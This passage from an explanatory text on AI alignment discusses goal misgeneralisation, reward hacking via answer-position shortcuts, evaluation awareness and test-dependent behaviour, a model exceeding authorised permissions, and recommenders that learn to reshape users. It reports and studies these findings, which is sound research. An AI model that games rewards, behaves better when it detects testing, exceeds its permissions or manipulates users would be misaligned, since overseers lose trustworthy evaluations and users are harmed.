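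More robust capabilities are normally an improvement, but they make the result worse if the model's objective fails to carry over to deployment. A delivery robot that freezes in an unfamiliar building causes less trouble than one that navigates it well but takes medicine to the wrong ward. Mikulik concedes that neither the robustness of capabilities nor the robustness of the objective has an obvious measure, whereas the overall drop in performance is easy to compute.

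### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure in experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralisation" to describe cases where a trained agent keeps its capabilities on a new distribution but pursues the wrong goal.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably.

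For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its reward was low because moving right no longer reliably led to the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, so this failure differs from that of a site that rewards clicks when its owners want satisfied readers.

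An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would reach it by accident. The trained agent reached the coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on its path.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Goal misgeneralisation became much less common when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over just the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

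A little variety in training does not always solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. CoinRun's levels varied widely in layout, enemies and obstacles from the beginning. This taught the agent to handle new levels, but not to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, because the coin was always there. A developer has to know which feature to vary, which is fairly easy in a game where someone arranged the coincidence on purpose.

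The goal an agent learns can be arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the learner's tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others.

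### Can behaviour show what a model is after?

The claim that the CoinRun agent "competently pursues the wrong goal" is an interpretation of its behaviour. The agent may have been pursuing the coin and become confused when the coin moved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot rule this out. They wrote about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

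They describe an agent by a reward function R, which encodes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For the CoinRun agent, at least three kinds of pair do so:

- R rewards reaching the right-hand end, and p is competent.
- R rewards getting the coin, and p makes the agent run past coins that are not at the end.
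- R penalises exactly the moves that the agent makes, and p always chooses the worst move available.

Any reward function can explain any policy π, because we can pair it with a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A planner that always returns the policy π, combined with a reward of zero everywhere, takes hardly more code than π itself, while a realistic account of someone's aims and biases takes more. Also, if some pair (p, R) is correct, then reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite aims. Watching the agent in more environments would not show which pair is correct, because they already assume complete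 knowledge of the policy.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* replies that this result rules out splitting behaviour into capabilities and objectives only when we make no further assumptions, and that in practice we have additional information all the time. We can often tell incompetence from a different aim by experimenting, for example by training the model a little further or changing its instructions. If an agent that had ignored moved coins started collecting them after a few examples, we would naturally conclude that it had been able to reach them all along.

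Langosco and colleagues ran such an experiment. In training, the coin had always been beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned "go to the wall" instead of "move right". To test this, they made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent and critic had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, moving right for the agent and the wall for the critic.

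*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a related check by scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, which plays no part in their training. One of its games rewards agents for using keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. Agents that did badly at the true goal could still do well at the wrong one, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain their failure.

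These experiments don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. To interpret the permeable wall, we have to assume something about the agent's planner, namely that an agent that wanted to stay at the wall would have managed to. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose also depends on assumptions. They compare how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward with how probable it is under an arbitrary fixed rule, and they call a policy goal-directed if the first probability is higher. This worked well in a small grid world, where paths that led efficiently to the wrong square counted as goal-directed and a policy that got stuck did not. But someone has to supply prior probabilities for the possible rewards, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

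The philosophical question may matter less to a developer than it seems. She never knows the policy completely, and she mainly wants to predict what the model will do on inputs she hasn't tried. The description "it moves right" correctly predicted what happened at the permeable wall, and "it goes to the wall" did not. A goal can be a useful summary of behaviour even if nobody can prove it is the agent's real goal.

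### Always choose A

The coin experiment has a close equivalent in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 questions, rewarding both correct answers and correct formatting. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. No reward was given in error, but a model could get the correct answer either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

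They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B scored 31% after this training, against 82% without it, and chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. With 135 questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 12 points, so small differences in this study mean little, but the 51-point drop is far larger than that. If the correct answers on the test had also all been A, a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.

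The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, however, kept their high accuracy under the same training and did not overuse A. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B was also one of the larger models tested and was badly affected.

Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. They wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Mishra and colleagues counted how often a model reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, this happened in 19% of answers according to a check for the correct final number, and in 66% according to another language model acting as judge. The two measures disagree widely, so the exact rate is uncertain. Without the biased training, both figures were at most 6%. This resembles the CoinRun agent, which could still cross levels but no longer used that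 skill to get the coin.

The habit also spread to unrelated inputs. Mishra and colleagues offered the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After biased training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options showed that the model had learned a preference for a position, at least on this one prompt. Anyone who tested it only with the harmful act as option A might have concluded that it had acquired bad values.

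Further training on shuffled questions fixed some models but not others. After 200 more steps, two of the three trained copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of questions from a general-knowledge benchmark.

### When the test is what differs

In these cases the training data tied the right behaviour to some incidental feature, such as a position or a colour. That feature could also be whatever distinguishes tests from real use. Test prompts may be tidier, for instance, or describe situations that seem too convenient. A model that behaves better on inputs with that feature will do better in every test than in deployment.

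How different can its failure rates be? The total variation distance, which earlier limited the size of the shift term, gives a bound. Suppose we mix test inputs and deployment inputs in equal numbers, and a discriminator has to say where each one came from. Let S be the set of inputs that it labels "deployment". Its accuracy is

½·P_use(S) + ½·(1 − P_test(S)) = ½ + ½·[P_use(S) − P_test(S)].

The largest value of the bracket over all sets S is the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of input, so the best possible discriminator has accuracy (1 + TV)/2. If that accuracy is 60%, the distance is 0.2.

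Now take a fixed model and let S be the inputs on which it fails. The same limit applies:

|failure rate in use − failure rate in testing| ≤ TV.

The bound allows a model that fails in 0.1% of tests to fail in 20.1% of real cases when the accuracy is 60%, even though that sounds like a fairly realistic test. This could happen if a fifth of real inputs were of a kind that never appears in testing and the model failed on all of them.

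The two failure rates are guaranteed to differ by no more than 0.1 points only if the best possible discriminator is right at most 50.05% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes about 7 million cases, by Hoeffding's inequality. A developer also only knows how well the discriminators she has tried perform. A better one may exist, so an observed accuracy of 60% shows that the distance is at least 0.2, but it may be larger.

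The bound describes the worst case. A model's failures would normally have little to do with the features that separate tests from use, so the real difference would be much smaller than the bound. But if a model can recognise a test, its behaviour could depend on exactly those features.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers measure the ability by showing a model records of past interactions and having it judge which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested 12 models this way, and the leading ones scored well above chance. Four openly available models had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment record, so 0.5 is chance.

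An AUROC puts a lower limit on the total variation distance between two groups, even though it is not an accuracy. If no threshold separates the groups by more than t, the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUROC of 0.78 in a single pooled comparison would imply a distance of at least 0.34 between the benchmark's test and deployment records. At that distance, the bound on failure rates is nearly useless.

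GPT-5.4's estimate of the probability that it was looking at a test depended on the question. For the same records of work-like tasks, the estimate was at most 0.05 when the question was about the motivation for the task and above 0.89 when it was about the task's origin.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This alone doesn't show that a model represents the idea of being tested, because the classifiers may rely on any difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

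A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. To find out whether it does, developers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and count remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and was not meant to teach it to spot tests.

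More recent models often make such remarks in some tests. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 expresses this awareness significantly more often than its earlier models. These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which studies how hints about a user's preferences affect a model's answers, 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in less than 5% of cases under every condition. The increase from 2% to 41.1% therefore isn't a trend, because the two figures come from different models and may come from different tests.

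What a model writes can also understate what it has recognised. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial guide to the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown by turn of conversation:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
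|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
| Written output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Of the clear turns, 7.6% showed awareness, and about six in seven of these showed it only internally. The 0.8% that showed it only in the output suggests that the internal method also misses some cases.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model might recognise every test and still behave as it would elsewhere. A model can also behave differently in tests without recognising them, like the models that always chose A, which needed only a habit that worked in one set of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

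Several results suggest that the effect on behaviour is often small. The same paper summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act little differently when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how readily 25 models comply with requests when they appear to be under observation and when they do not. Only five models showed a gap of more than 1%.

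However, comparing answers that mention testing with answers that don't gives only weak evidence, because the prompts that provoke such remarks may differ in other ways, and a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A better method is to change the model's awareness while keeping the prompt the same. Researchers do this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering the patterns associated with evaluation awareness changed how often a model complied with harmful requests.

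Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's system card review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, it found that inhibiting the patterns modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Other evaluations changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model may be somewhat more likely to take part in misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check with real users. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to verify.

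Suppose a model recognises 40% of its tests and never fails those, but fails the rest at its normal rate. If that rate is 5%, it will fail 3% of all its tests. If it recognised 99% of them, it would fail only 0.05%. Moderate awareness therefore still leaves a good deal of usable evidence, provided that the tests the model doesn't recognise resemble real use and that researchers can measure recognition reasonably well, which they can't do from written remarks alone.

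The same caution applies to a perfect score. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result together with the findings on evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

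## When does a learner exploit its influence on its own data?

If the news site's learner kept training on live clicks, the training may have favoured recommendations that drove the type B readers away. This can happen even if nobody planned it and the learner has no model of its effect on readers. Whether it happens depends on which consequences of a recommendation feed back into training.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

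"The learner has an incentive to drive readers away" could mean several things. Krueger and colleagues use four terms to keep them apart.

| An incentive is... | if... | On the news site |
|---|---|---|
| present | the behaviour would improve performance | The error rate falls when type B readers leave |
| hidden | the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Each update uses only the loss on the current click |
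| revealed | the learner would learn it, given enough capacity and training | The site runs twenty recommenders on separate groups of readers and keeps copying the one with the lowest error |
| pursued | the learner actually does it | The recommender drives type B readers away |

A learner that trains on a fixed log has no incentive to influence its data, because its predictions cannot change the log. The incentive appears once the learner trains on live clicks, even if the loss function stays the same.

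Developers routinely hide incentives from learners. For example, a model would score better on a test by memorising the answers, so developers keep the test set out of training. The incentive remains, but training cannot act on it.

Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour. A recommender might still accidentally bore type B readers until they leave. Hiding the incentive also gives the learner no reason to keep readers as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable, since people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

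*Agent Incentives* (2021) represents a decision problem as a causal diagram and gives a formal criterion for whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable through its decision. One of its examples is an algorithm that recommends posts to optimise clicks. Such a diagram can show that a recommender would gain by changing its users, but not whether a particular training algorithm would find that strategy.

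Watching a real system doesn't settle the matter either. A recommender may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals because it is too hard to predict which headlines drive people away, or because it gains more from improving its predictions. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any such incentive. In both, the learner can improve future performance only by doing slightly worse now, and it passes if it ignores that opportunity.

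### A bad prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the model predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both come from normal distributions with mean 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is usually σ², but it drops to 0 if the model's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5. There are no inputs, so the model consists only of its two predictions. The loss is the squared error.

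The best prediction for the current step is always 0 for both numbers. A model that always predicts 0 has an expected total loss of 1 + σ² per step. If the model instead always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂, its expected loss on y₂ rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but y₁ is then always exactly 0 and adds no loss. There is therefore an incentive to mispredict y₂ whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

In the experiments, learners trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, almost never exploited their influence on their own data. This method moves each prediction a little towards the actual value. Since y₂ averages 0, these moves pull the prediction for y₂ back towards 0. The update does not take into account the lower variance on the next step.

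### Adding an outer loop

Developers often automate the choice of training settings, which is a form of meta-learning, the use of machine learning to improve a learning procedure. An inner loop trains the model as usual, and an outer loop compares the results and adjusts the training. Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps of the inner loop, a number called the interval, the outer loop does the following:

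1. It scores every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It randomly changes each learner's hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each update.

The outer loop copies parameters as well as hyperparameters. In the supervised test the parameters are the predictions, so the outer loop can directly copy learners that mispredict y₂. A method that only adjusts hyperparameters has less control over what the model does.

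Krueger and colleagues scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. Suppose, for illustration, that σ² = 1 and random fluctuations have left one learner predicting 0.6 for y₂ while the others predict 0. Its expected loss on the last step is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, compared with 2 for the others. Single losses are noisy, but the outer loop is more likely to copy this learner than any of the others. This copying keeps restoring the higher prediction as gradient descent lowers it.

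With population-based training and large populations, learners often failed the test. The loss function had not changed, and neither had the inner training method.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The reinforcement-learning test turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game for one player. In the usual version, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here, the agent's own previous move takes the place of the other player's move.

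| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. It also puts the agent in the upper row next time, where every reward is 1 lower.

Suppose an agent defects with probability p on every move, independently of its other moves. Each reward equals −1/2, plus 1 if the last move was to cooperate, minus 1/2 if the current one is. The average reward is therefore

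−1/2 + (1 − p) − (1 − p)/2 = −p/2.

An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Over a long game, cooperation is best.

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next reward counts compared with the present one. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes the learner myopic, meaning that it should optimise only the present reward. It should therefore defect, which is the behaviour they wanted, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

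The policy was a single number that determined the probability of defecting. The inner loop used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. With γ = 0, REINFORCE counts only the immediate reward, and it learned to defect when used on its own.

Population-based training again changed the result. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and cooperation became common when populations were large and the intervals between copying were short. A large population is more likely to include a few unusually cooperative learners for the outer loop to copy. With short intervals, the outer loop copies more often, and REINFORCE presumably has less time to turn the copies back into defectors.

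They also varied the payoffs so that cooperating left the immediate payoff unchanged or increased it. These versions were baselines for distinguishing a systematic bias towards cooperation from randomness or poor optimisation.

### Why did the myopic learners cooperate?

An obvious explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. The inner loop uses only one reward, but the outer loop measures a learner's performance several moves later. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

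Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step and the outer loop received only one reward per learner. This happened because a learner's policy is correlated with its situation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably in the better row of the table. The outer loop scores the current policy, but part of that score comes from the previous move.

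Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners, no inner loop and an interval of one step. All five have been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defection. They describe the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the same rules.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
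| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |

From then on every learner cooperates. Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out, because a defector benefits from its earlier cooperation only once.

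In this miniature version, a population of defectors is just as stable. If one of five defectors starts to cooperate, it earns −1 on its first move, and the outer loop immediately replaces it. With an interval of two steps, it would earn −1 and then 0. Only the second reward counts towards its score, and 0 beats the others' −1/2, so the outer loop would copy the cooperator. Whether the learners end up pursuing the incentive can thus depend on the starting population and on the interval, which most developers would regard as a technical detail.

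### Cooperation without an outer loop

Correlation can have this effect even without meta-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of how good each action is. With γ = 0 and no information about the previous move, the Q-value of defecting is the average reward the agent has received when it defected. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect.

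Krueger and colleagues had the agent choose the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It therefore takes its preferred action 95% of the time, and we can work out what each action earns during a long run of either preference:

| Current preference | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Defect | −0.45 | −0.95 |

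Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows. But the agent does most of its cooperating in the upper row and most of its defecting in the lower one. When it averages over its whole history, the two actions can look about equally good even though defection was better at every moment, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

In three of the five runs that the paper shows in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, and its two Q-values both stayed around −0.07. In runs that ended in defection, the Q-values settled near −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the lower row of the table.

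The failure was less common than those five runs suggest. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. All the runs also had a special start, in which the agent had an artificial memory of defecting twice and earning −1/2, and its first move followed a cooperative one. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

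Economists have found a related effect between separate learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners that each have two dollars and can keep them or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the learners split it equally. Each learner always earns more by keeping its money, but both earn more if both contribute than if both keep their money. The learners don't remember past moves, so neither can punish the other for keeping its money. In simulations with large g, they still cooperated much of the time.

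While both learners cooperate, an occasional random defection brings a high reward, so eventually one learner switches to defection and the other soon follows. Mutual defection brings low rewards, and both learners quickly lower their estimates for defecting. Their estimates for cooperating have hardly changed, because a learner rarely updates its estimate for an action it rarely takes. Cooperation therefore has the higher estimate again, and the cycle restarts. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

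They approximate the learning process in continuous time and assume that both learners start with the same estimates. Under these assumptions, the learners always end in defection if the probability ε of a random move is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This threshold is about 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. Below it, some starting estimates lead to cooperation at least half the time. Algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same speed don't get caught in the cycle.

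*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that this theory can predict simulation results poorly. With hardly any random moves (ε = 0.00001), cooperation appeared only when g was at least 1.6, whereas the theory predicts it for values just above 1. Cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 raised the required g to about 1.8, even though the theory assumes tiny updates and so should fit better at lower rates.

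The two-player game supports the idea that Q-learners can settle into behaviour that is worse for them at every step because they misestimate the value of actions. It does not replicate the unit test, since its two learners influence each other and the main simulations of Banchio and Mantegazza use a discount factor of 0.9. People disagree about whether this behaviour is a fault. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that economists see cooperation between sellers as harmful to consumers, while reinforcement-learning researchers usually consider cooperation desirable.

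### A simulated news site

The unit tests isolate one incentive. To see whether the same algorithms would misbehave in something more like their intended use, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A single step goes as follows:

1. The simulation draws a user at random, with more loyal types appearing more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what this type of user will click and chooses an article for the top position.
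3. The user clicks an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that user type rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article increases slightly, and its other interests shrink to compensate.

The change in loyalty causes an induced covariate shift, and the change in interests causes an induced concept shift. If large enough, both shifts make the recommender's task easier, because predicting users takes hardly any skill when they are all of one type and share one dominant interest.

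Every trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the user population. In 20 trials, population-based training scored the recommenders on accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst, without changing any hyperparameters. Another 20 trials used the same random seeds but no copying.

The recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner. Their user base and their users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a typical site had only one type of user left.

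The user base would change faster even if the outer loop rewarded only good predictions, because a more accurate recommender shows people articles they like, which makes them more loyal. To test whether the outer loop had revealed an incentive, Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more shift of both kinds. Below 60%, it produced less, perhaps because recommenders trained this way reached a given accuracy sooner and their users had had less time to change. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up on the incentive.

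Users also changed without population-based training, because every recommendation affects them in the simulation. The experiment measures how much the outer loop adds to this change. The result held across different settings only if the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, the rate was 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests, but the two rates work differently and are not directly comparable.

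### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up some reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. If there are more learners than steps between outer-loop evaluations, no learner returns to a previous copy before its next evaluation.

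In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by 1/2 now and raises its successor's by 1. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so a learner that cooperates helps a competitor and is less likely to be copied. Context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without meta-learning. It also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating more than half the time.

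Context swapping worked less well with ten learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative, perhaps because the previous occupant in such a small population is often a copy of the learner that replaces it. That would restore some of the correlation that swapping is supposed to break.

Context swapping failed in the simulated news site. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or size of the shift. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site start with the same users but become different over time, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method inappropriate for this environment and tried it only for completeness. A real news site would face the same problem if it rotated recommenders among groups of readers. It would also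 have to keep the groups from influencing each other, since the method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others.

### What counts as myopic?

In both unit tests, influence brings only future benefits, so a truly myopic learner has nothing to gain from it. Outside such tests, influence can bring immediate benefits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which a recommender optimising only for the next click should choose. A recommender with a longer horizon should avoid it because it leaves users disillusioned.

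The length of the horizon can matter in odd ways. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Adding up the rewards shows which choice is better:

| Horizon | Better choice |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Influence is not yet possible |
| 2 to 5 steps | Leave the person alone |
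| 6 to 15 steps | Influence the person |
| 16 steps or more | Leave the person alone |

A developer who wanted to remove this incentive could shorten the horizon or lengthen it, but either change might create a different incentive elsewhere.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* observes that it is often not obvious whether a system is really myopic. With population-based training, every inner loop in the prisoner's dilemma had a discount factor of 0, but the complete training procedure did not behave like a myopic learner. People can act as an outer loop too. If a news site's staff try several recommenders each month and keep the one whose readers click most predictably, they are selecting for any influence that makes readers' clicks more predictable within a month, even if each recommender trains on single clicks.

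### The algorithm as part of the specification

Someone who runs a real recommender can infer very little from the size of the shift in the simulation. Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into every environment, and they describe their news site as an extremely crude representation of reality. Real users have more than ten kinds of interest, and they also respond to friends, rival sites and events.

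The experiments are better evidence about learning algorithms, because they show that the outer loop alone can change what a learner does when the loss, the inner algorithm and the environment are held fixed. One example is enough to refute the assumption that a myopic inner loop guarantees myopic behaviour. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a learner that doesn't exploit its influence in a two-number prediction problem might still find a different way to influence people in a richer environment. The Q-learning agent would have passed every time if nobody had tried the special start.

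Later research has studied the theory of such incentives and the behaviour of competing Q-learners, but it has not settled how often deployed systems act this way. In 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* still listed it as an open question whether the reinforcement-learning recommenders then in use discover harmful long-term ways of influencing people. The question also applies to language models trained on user feedback, which can get better ratings by changing what users want as well as by giving better answers.

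Krueger and colleagues argue that the loss or reward is an incomplete specification of a system, although developers usually treat it as the specification and the training algorithm as an efficient way to meet it. A performance measure defines the goal but not the acceptable means, and the training algorithm helps determine which means the learner finds. On the news site, a learner can predict clicks accurately by improving its predictions or by making readers more predictable. Gradient descent on single clicks mostly searches for the first, while population-based training on the same clicks can also select for the second. Switching from gradient descent to population-based training therefore deserves the same review as a change to the loss function, even though it may look like routine tuning.

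## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, developers usually retrain it on recent data. This works well if the data changed for reasons unrelated to the model. If the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another, and the developers may have to retrain yet again. Repeated retraining may never settle on one model, and if it does, that model may not be a good one.

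### Repeated risk minimisation

Perdomo and colleagues study retraining through an idealised procedure called repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer deploys the current model, observes the whole distribution it produces, and fits the next model to that distribution:

next model = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(current model)).

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), of all available models. A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once and comparing it with other candidates on the resulting data, but to check whether it is optimal, she would have to score each candidate on the data that candidate would itself produce. If models do not influence the data, the two checks give the same answer.

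### A lender that raises its own default rates

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts that the applicant will probably default. The high rate makes default more likely. The earlier biased-coin example, with different numbers, can be a simple model of this bank.

Half the applicants have a warning sign in their records (x = +1) and half do not (x = −1). The outcome y is 1 if the applicant defaults. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

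P(y = 1 | x) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x.

Here μ is the strength of the warning sign when the bank treats everyone alike, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. These values give default rates much higher than a real bank's, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

With squared loss, the risk of model θ on data produced by model φ is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ².

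This is lowest at θ = μ + εφ, so each round of retraining replaces φ with 0.1 + 0.25φ.

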